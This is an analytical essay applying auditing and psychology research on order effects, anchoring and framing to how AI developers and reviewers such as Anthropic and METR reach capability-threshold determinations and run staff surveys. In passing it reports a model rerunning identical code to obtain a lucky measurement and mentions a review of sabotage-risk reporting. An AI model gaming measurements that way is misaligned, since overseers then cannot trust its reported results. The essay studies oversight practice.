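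The amount of material may explain part of the disagreement. In *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000) gave familiar tasks with a heavy load of information to highly experienced partners and managers in one experiment and to 87 insolvency practitioners in another. Experience did not reduce order effects under these conditions. It may help people weigh a few facts together, but this advantage seems to disappear when there is enough material to review, and capability dossiers contain a lot.

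Specific knowledge seems to reduce recency a little more than seniority does. In the first German experiment, general demographic factors such as years in auditing had no effect on recency, but auditors who knew the company's industry, steel, showed less of it. A virologist might similarly be less affected by the order of results about viruses. But industry knowledge had no significant effect in the second experiment, which was closer to a real review because it used a longer file and asked for a single final answer.

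Two other studies suggest that the relationship between experience and order effects is not linear. The materiality experiment found significant recency among newly hired staff and among the most experienced auditors. *Investigating the Effect of the Order of Providing Information* (2023), an Iranian study of going-concern judgments, found that order affected auditors with moderate experience less than it affected beginners or veterans. If this pattern is real, the most senior person would be a poor safeguard against order effects, but the evidence for it is limited to two studies of different tasks.

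Koch and colleagues focused more on temperament, and gave participants a 30-item questionnaire that measures how sceptical a person generally is. Some of its questions cover how people examine evidence, including whether they question claims, suspend judgment and want to know more. In the first experiment, order shifted estimates by 16.5 points among auditors who scored in the lower half on these questions and by 7.6 points among those in the upper half. The more sceptical auditors reacted to bad news in much the same way whether it came first or last, while the others reacted about 8 points more strongly when it came last.

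The formal test of this comparison was inconclusive (p = 0.087), and the score on the whole questionnaire had no significant effect on recency. In the second experiment, more sceptical auditors said they had concentrated harder, and this relationship was strong. The link between greater concentration and less recency was again only marginally significant. Senior staff did not score significantly higher on the evidence questions than junior staff, so a developer could not rely on job titles to find sceptical reviewers.

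The task an auditor has just finished can affect his or her next judgment. *Does performing other audit tasks affect going-concern judgments?* describes an experiment in which senior staff first completed a different part of an audit and then judged whether the company would survive. Although they all had identical information, those whose earlier task involved good news about the company made more positive judgments than those whose task involved bad news. The task seems to have drawn their attention to the evidence connected with it. A biologist who ran an uplift trial and an engineer who ran coding tests could therefore read the same dossier in the same order and still weigh its parts differently.

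### Why the results conflict

Monroe and Ng (2000), in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, found no order effect when 70 auditors assessed inherent risk in a case study. Inherent risk is the risk of errors in the accounts before the company's controls are considered. Monroe and Ng suggest that the auditors leaned towards caution because underestimating the risk would lead to a badly planned audit. A reviewer who assumes the worst whatever the order of the evidence will show no order effect, but the assessment may still be inaccurate. Similarly, a developer that treated every doubtful model as dangerous would be consistent but would raise false alarms. With 70 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

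Primacy, the extra influence of information seen first, is less common in this research but does occur. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) cites a 1999 paper by Anderson and Maletta on primacy and the role of risk in auditors' judgments. The Iranian study also found primacy. The last section of a dossier therefore may not always be the one that gets too much weight.

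Trotman and Wright (2000) reviewed the experiments on auditors and called the results mixed. Two new studies in the same issue of the journal also disagreed, with Arnold and colleagues finding a recency effect and Monroe and Ng finding none. In *Belief Revision in Accounting*, Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) criticized most studies for changing one factor at a time and ignoring how the factors interact. For example, two studies of auditors' experience can reach opposite conclusions because one used a short file and the other a long one, and neither study will show that file length caused the difference.

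Pietsch and Messier write that research in auditing, tax and financial accounting generally confirms recency. When the evidence is mixed, recency is most dependable if people have to give a new estimate after each item. If they answer only at the end, it tends to appear when the material is demanding and disappear when the items are few, short and familiar. According to Pietsch and Messier, the 2005 review concluded that recency over short series depends on effort rather than experience. This would explain why requiring people to document or justify their conclusions has reduced recency in some experiments. Recency may also be weaker in group decisions, as *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) found.

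Order effects are harder to predict in long files. The belief-adjustment model predicts a pull towards primacy, but several experiments with amateur investors found recency in long series. Gelardi (2010), in *Information Quantity and Order in Students' Tax Research Judgements*, gave undergraduates four, eight or twelve pieces of information and found that the longer series seemed to produce most of the recency. This evidence suggests that recency is more likely than primacy in a long dossier, but a dossier is much longer than twelve items, and people may well tire at page 200 in a way that they do not at item 12.

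Deadlines could strengthen order effects. Pietsch and Messier expected moderate time pressure to reduce recency by making people try harder, and severe pressure to increase it by overloading them. They noted in 2017 that research had not tested how time pressure changes order effects in auditing. The Iranian study has since found that a time limit strengthened the effect of order on auditors. The same may happen to reviewers who have to finish assessing an AI model before its planned release.

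### When the evidence has dates

The order of events can itself be informative. A company that had bad news in March and good news in October may be recovering, so an auditor who gives more weight to the October news could be responding to the company's progress rather than to the order in which they read the evidence.

Favere-Marchesi separated these two possibilities in *“Order Effects” Revisited* (2006). Auditors used mixed evidence to judge whether a company would survive. One group received the evidence without dates. A second received dated evidence in chronological order. A third received dated evidence in which the reading order varied independently of the order of events, so an auditor might read about an October event before a March one.

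The first two groups of auditors showed recency effects of similar size. The third group took account of the chronology, and the effect of reading order fell significantly. The auditors with dated evidence also chose audit opinions that matched the trend in the events. They could evidently work out the sequence of events and use it, at least in an experimental case.

This is encouraging for capability reviews, where evidence often comes from successive snapshots of a model in training. Suppose an early snapshot fails a test of research ability and a later one passes. A reviewer who reads about the failure last can still see from the dates that the model improved, but without dates might assume that the failure reflects the model's current ability.

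In the experiment, undated evidence and dated evidence in chronological order produced similar results, so chronological order alone does not prevent recency effects. It also makes them harder to recognise, because a reader who sensibly follows the trend and one who merely overweights the last page will give similar answers.

Following the trend is also right only when the thing under study has changed. A company's finances change between March and October. But if testers give the same model snapshot a coding test on Monday and an interview on Friday, the results can't show that the model improved during the week. A reviewer who sees a weak result followed by a strong one may mistake the difference between the two tests for a rising trend.

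Test and publication dates can reverse the order in which a developer made a model's snapshots. Results from an uplift trial on an earlier snapshot, like the one for Mythos Preview, may arrive last and look like the newest evidence, although they describe an older version of the model. A reviewer judging progress therefore needs to know when the developer made each snapshot.

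## Reading the conclusion before the evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, people read a piece of evidence first. Readers of a system card or risk report usually see the conclusion first, because the developer has already decided whether the model crossed the threshold and summarises that decision near the front.

That verdict is itself evidence, because Anthropic's staff know their models better than outsiders do. An outsider who hears that the staff think a model falls short of the threshold has some reason to agree. Under Bayes' rule, the verdict has a likelihood ratio, as any test result does, and the reader should multiply the odds by it once, wherever it appears. Someone who also reads the tests and surveys behind the verdict should count it only for what the staff know beyond them. An early verdict does harm if it also changes how the reader weighs the later items,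 because the reader then counts it several times.

### Anchoring

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with an obviously irrelevant number. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust in the right direction, but stop too soon.

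Anchoring also affects professionals answering questions about their own field. In 1981, Joyce and Biddle asked one group of auditars whether significant fraud by senior management occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 large audited companies, and another group whether it occurred in more than 200. When the auditors then gave their own estimates, the first group averaged about 17 per 1,000 and the second about 43. The gap between the estimates was 14% of the gap between the anchors, compared with 36% for the wheel. The auditors' knowledge may have protected them a little, although the two questions are too different for a fair comparison. *Post-decision inference editing of supportive and counterindicative signals among external auditors* (2002) cites evidence that anchoring and similar biases are often weaker when experts do tasks from their own jobs.

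Although a determination is a yes or no, a reader can easily turn "not crossed, with less confidence than before" into a starting probability of, say, 20%, and then adjust it too little after reading the evidence.

### Predecisional distortion

An anchored reader may assess every item correctly and still end up too close to the starting point. Predecisional distortion biases the assessments themselves, so that people who lean towards one answer see new information as supporting it more than it does. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found this among people who already preferred one option, and also among people with no initial preference once they began to favour one.

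Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo looked for the same effect in jurors. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes how they gave 126 students the background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case, and gave similar material to another 122. The students first watched a 20-minute video for prospective Wisconsin jurors that warned against hasty conclusions. As they read, they marked which side each item favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win. Newswise reports that 75% of the students showed some distortion towards the verdict they were leaning towards, and that an experiment with 148 prospective jurors also supported the prediction. The 75% figure is less striking than it seems, because chance alone would make about half of the students look slightly biased in that direction.

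The effect on each item can be small. Carlson and Pearo found in 2004 that graduate students and university staff choosing between two wines distorted information in favour of the leading wine by an average of 0.43 points on a nine-point scale. But small distortions add up. The balanced dossier from earlier has two items that double the odds of a crossing and two that halve them, so it should leave a reader at 50%. A reader who leans towards "not crossed" throughout, and treats each item as 20% weaker evidence of a crossing than it is, multiplies the odds by 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4 and finishes at 29%. A balanced dossier of eight such items would leave the same reader at 14%. More evidence should gradually dilute an anchor, but it adds to the total effect of this distortion.

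*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports an experiment with 223 people in which leaving out questions about which way they were leaning after each item did not significantly affect their final choices. This suggests that the questions themselves do not cause the bias. Distortion also occurs when people judge one option by itself, as Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) studied in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. That task is closer to a yes-or-no determination about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

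Professional training seems to reduce distortion only somewhat. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, auditors and salespeople both distorted information substantially, but auditors did so less. Holding people accountable for their decisions reduced distortion slightly among salespeople but not among auditors. The prospect of review may therefore do little to reduce distortion among capability specialists, who already expect colleagues to check their work.

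### Selective search

A reader who fairly weighs every item they read can still reach the wrong conclusion if they mostly read items that support what they already believe. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants, William Hart and colleagues found that people chose information that agreed with their existing view about twice as often as information that challenged it.

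People seem to search for evidence differently once they have made a decision. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers’ information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of consumer choices and found no tendency to look for supporting information before a choice. In the third study, they also tested for the well-known bias towards supporting information after a choice, and found it. Someone who leans one way may therefore search fairly but misread the results, while someone who has decided may stop looking for problems. If so, selective search is a greater danger for staff who have made a determination and are collecting material to explain it than for an outsider who is still undecided.

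### When someone else has already decided

People in these experiments usually leaned toward a conclusion on their own, but in a capability review the leaning often comes from someone else. Experiments with auditors have tested the effect of that kind of outside influence.

Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, gave auditors a going-concern case and told some of them a partner's view before they evaluated the evidence and the others the same view afterwards. Those who heard it first saw individual items as more consistent with the partner's view and made final judgments closer to it. Both groups knew the partner's view, so simple deference does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect learning the supervisor's view earlier to increase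 that agreement. Reviewers who make the same mistake would see no reason to care whether they read a developer's verdict before or after the evidence.

The closest parallel to a developer's system card is the assessment that an American company's management must make of its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the company's accounts. Management classifies each weakness by severity, and the auditor then classifies it separately. The most severe grade, a "material weakness", requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion on the controls.

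*Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) calls management the "first mover" and the auditor the "second mover". The study found that knowing management's classification of a weakness influenced auditors' own initial assessments. The auditors could not ignore the classification, even though they were not deliberately using it as a source of information. Its influence shrank when they had to evaluate and write down how likely the weakness was to affect the accounts, and by how much.

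This influence matters more if whoever judges first tends to err in one direction. In a 2011 study of records of 3,990 control deficiencies, Bedard and Graham found that management had at first understated the severity of 71.4% of the problems that were eventually classified as material weaknesses. An AI developer also has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold, since crossing one brings extra duties.

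Auditors sometimes resist a conclusion they have been given. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2008 that a favourable assessment from management swayed less experienced senior auditors but not more experienced ones. In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) had auditors review a colleague's memo, which was either neutral or slanted to emphasise the evidence for its conclusion. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted. A developer's verdict may therefore be more persuasive in a document that seems even-handed.

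Even irrelevant context can affect a review. Bloomberg BNA describes an experiment in which 119 audit managers reviewed another auditor's judgments about a company's inventory. Their recommendations could differ widely depending on whether that auditor had found the company's controller pleasant or arrogant.

The best-known example comes from forensic science. In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron asked five experienced fingerprint examiners to compare two prints, and told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each examiner actually received a pair they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Only one still called it a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was tiny, and nobody re-examined old pairs without hearing the story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain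 some of the reversals. Some forensic scientists now recommend sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the mark before learning about the case.

### The order of the Mythos Preview dossier

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, presents its case on automated research in this order:

| Pages | Content |
|---|---|
| 14 | Determination that the model does not cross the threshold |
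| 18–19 | Warning that the assessment involves judgment calls; determination repeated |
| 20–33 | Chemical and biological evidence |
| 34–35 | Determination repeated; explanation of the threshold |
| 35–36 | Saturated research tests |
| 37 | Survey of 18 staff |
| 37–41 | Main reason for the determination; three examples of model failures |
| 41–43 | Trend in capabilities, which bends upwards |
| 43–44 | Four reasons to discount the bend |
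| 44–45 | External tests |
| 46 | Determination repeated |

A reader who starts at the beginning sees the determination three times before reaching the detailed evidence. The early statements also include caveats. On page 14, Anthropic discloses its reduced confidence and that the model's gains were above the previous trend.

Anthropic did not use the saturated tests in the determination, and included them only to compare the model with its predecessors. One of the 18 staff surveyed thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it.

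Anthropic gives its main reason next. Its staff had used the model extensively, and the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic illustrates this with three failures. The model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four factual errors. It gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that a single test could have settled. It also ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

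For the trend, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score and compared the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the timeline. Since the threshold concerns a doubling, this was the most awkward result for the determination, and Anthropic gives four reasons why it does not show a doubling caused by AI:

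- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.
- The trend reflects help from earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to later ones.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.
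- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic followed them up.

In the external tests, the model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It worked under severe time limits but judged the quality of its own ideas poorly.

If anchoring affects these judgments, people who read from page 14 onwards will estimate a lower chance of a crossing than people who read pages 35 to 45 with every statement of the verdict removed. Recency could have the opposite effect, because the trend and the external tests come near the end.

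Predecisional distortion predicts that a reader who has accepted the determination will give more weight to the one insight the model missed than to the four it rediscovered. It also predicts that this reader will attribute the lone "yes" in the survey to a misunderstanding, and will find the four reasons for discounting the trend more convincing than other readers would.

Knowing a test's result can also change how reliable the test seems. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) found in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* that auditors overrate a weak test once it has given a clean result, but less so if they consider its weaknesses beforehand. Anthropic might therefore have looked less hard for flaws in the trend if it had been flat. On page 35, before giving the result, Anthropic explains that a flat trend would be reassuring while a rising one would need further investigation.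 It is reasonable to treat the two results differently, but the order of the pages doesn't show whether Anthropic decided to do so before seeing the result.

Selective search would affect which evidence people read or collect. A reader persuaded by page 34 might study the failures closely and skip the external tests. Anthropic found its examples by scanning internal reports of problems, which are a poor place to look for successes. It also followed up the claims that the model had made major contributions, and acknowledges that focusing on positive claims introduces some selection bias. Both searches had a sensible purpose, and neither makes the determination wrong, but their results are not a random sample of the model's work.

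The page order could have affected only later readers, not the determination, which was made before the document was finished. Staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before publication, and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have seen the evidence in a different order.

### METR's exchange with Anthropic

METR's reviewers had Anthropic's conclusion and arguments from the start of their review of the February risk report. An appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the process. On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement with some of the evidence behind the report, including the questions from its staff survey and an internal review of the report. The two organisations could discuss it in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements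 on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

On 27 April, METR sent two versions of the finished review. One assessed the risk report as it then stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. The updated version leaves out two criticisms:

- Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff in its survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue.
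- The survey asked whether "modest" improvements to the software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's report left out the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result. METR called this a minor issue.

With these two criticisms gone, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the available evidence. It still objected to the reasoning, partly because the survey's wording might anchor staff towards understating the model's abilities. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

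The exchange corrected an error. METR learned about the unanswered question from its correspondence with Anthropic, so a reviewer with only the public report could easily have missed it.

It also gave Anthropic's account of the evidence a head start of more than seven weeks. METR organised its assessment around claims taken from the risk report, a format that encourages reviewers to ask whether each claim is supported rather than what they would have concluded from the evidence themselves. METR did go beyond Anthropic's argument by pointing out that AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it, a possibility missing from the report. It was also willing to call the evidence inadequate, which counts against strong anchoring. Its agreement with the overall conclusion is harder to interpret. The later evidence that METR relied on may well justify that agreement, but a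 reviewer who had adjusted too little from Anthropic's starting point would also have agreed.

Publishing two versions at least keeps the corrections from hiding the original errors, and METR recommends that readers use the original. METR (2026) had also published two versions in March, when it reviewed the 11 February and 3 March texts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But both versions of the later review date from the end of the exchange, so comparing them shows what Anthropic's expected corrections changed, but not whether seven weeks of discussion had changed METR's view.

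Outside organisations can also begin with their own questions. After a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic's report and the review both went through several revisions, METR wrote that third parties should make their own assessments as well as check developers' claims. It made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which did not need the participating companies' approval. This approach reduces the influence of a developer's wording, but reviewers still need a way to learn of mistakes that only the developer can spot.

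### Whether readers need the conclusion first

A 245-page document that gave its conclusion only at the end would be hard to follow, because readers need some idea of what it is leading up to in order to know which details matter. Bransford and Johnson tested this kind of guidance in 1972 by playing people a vague passage about washing clothes. People who were told the topic beforehand recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas. Those who were told afterwards recalled 2.7, no better than the 2.8 recalled by people who were never told.

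But those listeners benefited from knowing the topic, which is different from knowing the verdict. A dossier can begin with the threshold and an outline of the evidence, and state the determination later. The best order also depends on the reader. A board member who has to act on the determination needs to know it straight away, and so does anyone who will read only two pages. Someone checking the determination has good reason to read it last.

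Putting the verdict last would not prevent all distortion. *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports that people distorted information in favour of whichever product was ahead so far, even when they had no prior preference and did not have to make a choice. A reader who started the Mythos Preview case with the saturated tests would first see a table of very high scores and might then underweight the failures that follow, a bias that would come from the evidence rather than from the company that built the model.

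## How the question is worded and who is asked again

Some of the evidence in a dossier is people's answers to questions, and the wording of those questions can shift the answers before anyone reads the dossier. METR saw and publicly criticised the questions in the 16-person staff survey behind Anthropic's determination on Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders know a good deal about how Anthropic got its answers.

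### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on staff opinion because its tests were becoming less able to rule out the entry-level threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on one suite of research tasks, just above the rule-out line of 0.6. On a task of making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software around it, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. In the model's system card, Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

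Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic acknowledged that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, and that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The broader sample may have lowered the estimates. The median participant reported a productivity gain of 100%, and Anthropic described the estimates as more modest than those from heavy users.

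METR's updated review describes an Anthropic staff survey whose main question was whether the company could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4, within three months and with modest improvements to the software and tools around the model. Staff could see which decision depended on their answers, because the survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and Anthropic was then applying level 3 of its AI Safety Levels (ASL). The opening statement, in bold, called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The main question was in a table under a heading that asked staff for capabilities that an L4 would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

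Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought a replacement was likely with three months of improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only the five who had given higher answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The headline result was that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

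The system card includes the original answers and the follow-up. In the February risk report's table of evidence, Anthropic gives only the outcome, saying that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold "as defined". One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that does not make the response a no. On its summary page, METR described the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. In the full review, it suggested reporting that one person had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

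### How METR graded the problems

METR graded each problem by how much it affected the risk report's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue added meaningful uncertainty, but the conclusion still held.

| Feature of the survey or its reporting | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| Title, opening statement and table heading | Minor |
| Follow-up with staff who gave higher answers | Minor |
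| Only 16 responses | Minor |
| Lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
| "Modest" left out of the published question | Minor (original review only) |

METR did not use its "critical" grade, which was for problems likely to change the conclusion. Without the evidence that appeared after the model's release, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic's answers had been inadequate.

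METR saw nothing inappropriate in telling staff what the survey was for, but thought the survey's title and opening statement could plausibly make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. METR's concern about anchoring was with the table heading.

METR was right to treat the lowest answer option as a more serious problem than the heading. A leading heading may change a few answers, but an option that covers everything below 50% hides what people think even when they answer honestly. Someone who sees a 1% chance has to tick the same box as someone who sees a 45% chance. If all 16 participants had put the chance that the model could become a replacement at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

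The range of options can also influence people's answers, because they treat it as a hint about what is normal. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours when the lowest option was "up to half an hour", compared with 38% when it was "up to two and a half hours". Two of the three answer grades in Anthropic's results were above 50%, so the scale might have pushed answers up while the heading pushed them down.

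METR's doubts about staff judgment came from its own research. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. These developers overrated AI, whereas METR feared that the survey's wording would lead respondents to underrate it. The sizes of these two errors are unknown, so they may not cancel out.

### Asking only some people again

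Anthropic had a good reason to contact the five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their answer to the main question, such as that the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had barely improved their productivity. The main question also combined a hypothetical set of improvements, a deadline, a probability and a company job grade, so a busy person could easily have answered a simpler one, such as whether the model could do much of a junior colleague's work. If Anthropic had left those answers alone, it would have published figures it had reason to think were wrong.

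But the eleven who gave the lowest answer could also have misread the question. Some may have judged the model as it was that day, without three months of improvements, or considered whether it could replace them rather than a junior colleague. Estimates of the productivity gain went as high as 700%. Anthropic would have had as much reason to send a clarifying message to anyone who reported a gain like that and still answered "unlikely" as it had to send one to the people it contacted.

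Following up only one side can change how capable a model looks, even when the participants and the model stay the same. Suppose that anyone asked again switches sides with a probability of 0.3, whatever they said at first. Following up only the five people who gave higher answers leaves an expected 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 higher answers. Following up all 16 people also turns an expected 11 × 0.3 = 3.3 lower answers into higher ones, for a total of 6.8, or about twice as many.

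The figure of 6.8 is not necessarily closer to the truth, since random switching pulls any count towards half of the group. The two sides' first answers may also have differed in reliability. If only 5% of the eleven switched, following up with everyone would leave about four higher answers, close to the 3.5 left by following up with one side. If about 14% of the eleven switched, the count would stay at five. Anthropic could have found out how many would switch by sending eleven more messages.

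The actual follow-up was more lopsided than the example. Four of the five people switched to the lowest answer, and the fifth never gave a direct answer. If each person had a 0.3 chance of switching, at least four of the five would switch only about 3% of the time, so ordinary wavering is a poor explanation. Either most of the five had misunderstood the question, or something in the conversations changed their answers.

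METR suspected that staff might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey. It found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes a similar concern from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for "groupthink and professional/social pressure" in a survey of a company's own employees.

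Medical researchers have had the same problem with selective rechecking. In the 1990s, some laboratories compared new genetic tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in a culture. When the new test found an infection that the culture had missed, they ran a further test to decide which result was right, but they did not recheck samples on which the two methods agreed. In 1996, Alula Hadgu criticised this procedure, known as discrepant analysis, because it biased the results in favour of the new test. Even if every correction was right, the total could still be misleading because the laboratories had looked for only one kind of mistake.

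Anthropic may not have needed the follow-up to reach its conclusion. It had not set a cutoff for the survey in advance, but wrote that a model past the threshold should receive many affirmative answers across most or all of the company's areas of work. Five out of 16 arguably falls short of that. Anthropic had also found real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It could have published the first answers, explained its doubts about them and still concluded that the model was below the threshold.

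### What experiments on framing would predict

The simplest framing effect, which psychologists call attribute framing, comes from describing the same feature in positive or negative terms. In 1988, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when people tasted the meat. If this applies to AI models, staff who use a model every day should be less sensitive to wording than board members who only read about it.

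Professional training does not remove framing effects. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term prospects but carried a risk of death during the operation. Of those shown survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown the same figures as death rates. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

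Capability reports can also describe the same result as a success rate or a failure rate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes CoBench, a test in which models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model in August, succeeded on 62.8%, and the company could equally have written that it failed on 37.2%. Mowshowitz considers the score remarkably high but notes that it is well short of the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute for its research staff.

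The choice of tasks can also frame a score. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. This makes the test better at distinguishing strong models, but readers may think Model 2 can diagnose 62.8% of all such problems. If Anthropic had removed half of the original problems, and Model 2 could diagnose all of the removed ones, its score on the full set would be about 81%. The 85% mark would also need adjusting, because it applies to the harder set.

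The heading in the Opus 4.6 survey is closer to hypothesis framing, in which the question suggests a conclusion to check. In 1978, Mark Snyder and William Swann asked one group of people to interview a stranger to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert, and asked another group to check for introversion. Interviewers tended to choose questions that would bring out the trait they were checking for. Staff asked to list what a model lacks will likewise tend to think of its failures, and may then have those failures in mind when they estimate whether it could do a job.

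Evidence from auditors suggests that the effect of wording may be modest. In 1984, Thomas Kida asked one group of auditors whether a company would fail and another whether it would remain viable, and had them list the relevant facts. He found only limited evidence that auditors favoured facts supporting the conclusion suggested by the question. Both groups paid more attention to signs of failure, perhaps because auditors get into trouble for missing a failure. Ken Trotman and Jennifer Sng extended the experiment in 1989 and found that the effect of the wording depended on what the auditors already expected. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, asking for the chance of failure instead of survival made no significant difference.

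Wording seems to matter more when it changes what an auditor looks for. Craig Emby found in the 1990s that auditors planned more testing when asked about the risk in a company's internal controls than when asked about their strength. Capability reviewers may similarly request different tests depending on whether they are asked "how might this model accelerate research?" or "what still stops it?"

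These results support METR's decision to grade the heading as a minor issue, but they may not apply to staff at an AI company. Auditors' caution made them look for failures however the question was worded, and the staff have no comparable training to look for signs that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The survey on Claude Mythos Preview

In the Mythos Preview survey, one of the 18 staff said a replacement was already possible, and four put the chance at 50% within three months. Anthropic published these answers without following up, but said it suspected the numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

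Publishing the first answers was an improvement because it showed readers what staff had said before anyone discussed it with them. The first answers were 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview, or 31% and 28%, which shows no rise. The headline results suggest that staff opinion shifted sharply in two months, but they are not comparable, since they set 0 of 16 after discussion against 5 of 18 before it. The lack of a rise is surprising, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much larger step than usual. The groups were small and the wording may have differed, so the surveys may have been too crude to detect the improvement. Staff might also have judged the newer model by a stricter standard.

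Anthropic's suspicion that the numbers would fall also depends on the earlier follow-up, in which it questioned only people who gave higher answers. That follow-up didn't test how many lower answers would have risen, so it can't show which way the total would move if everyone had the same conversation.

### "Consistent with" being below the threshold

Anthropic described the Mythos Preview survey as "consistent with" the model not being a drop-in L4 and not putting the company on track to make two years of progress in one. That description is accurate, but a result can be equally consistent with a model being below or above the threshold.

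Suppose a survey of 18 people has a 90% chance of producing five or fewer higher answers if the model is below the threshold. That result is clearly consistent with the model being below. But if the chance is still 60% when the model is above the threshold, perhaps because staff are slow to recognise the change, the likelihood ratio for a crossing is 0.6 divided by 0.9, or two-thirds. A reader who started with a 50% probability of a crossing should lower it only to 40%.

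Now suppose that a model above the threshold would produce so few higher answers only 5% of the time. The ratio is then one-eighteenth, and the same reader should move from 50% to about 5%. The same survey result fits "below the threshold" equally well in both cases, so before relaxing, a reader needs to know how likely that result would be if the model were above the threshold.

Accountants use different standard wording for stronger and weaker conclusions. After a full audit, they state that the accounts present a company's position fairly. A more limited review leads only to a statement that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. Readers who know the convention can tell that the second statement rests on less checking, but the phrase "consistent with" has no such agreed meaning in a system card.

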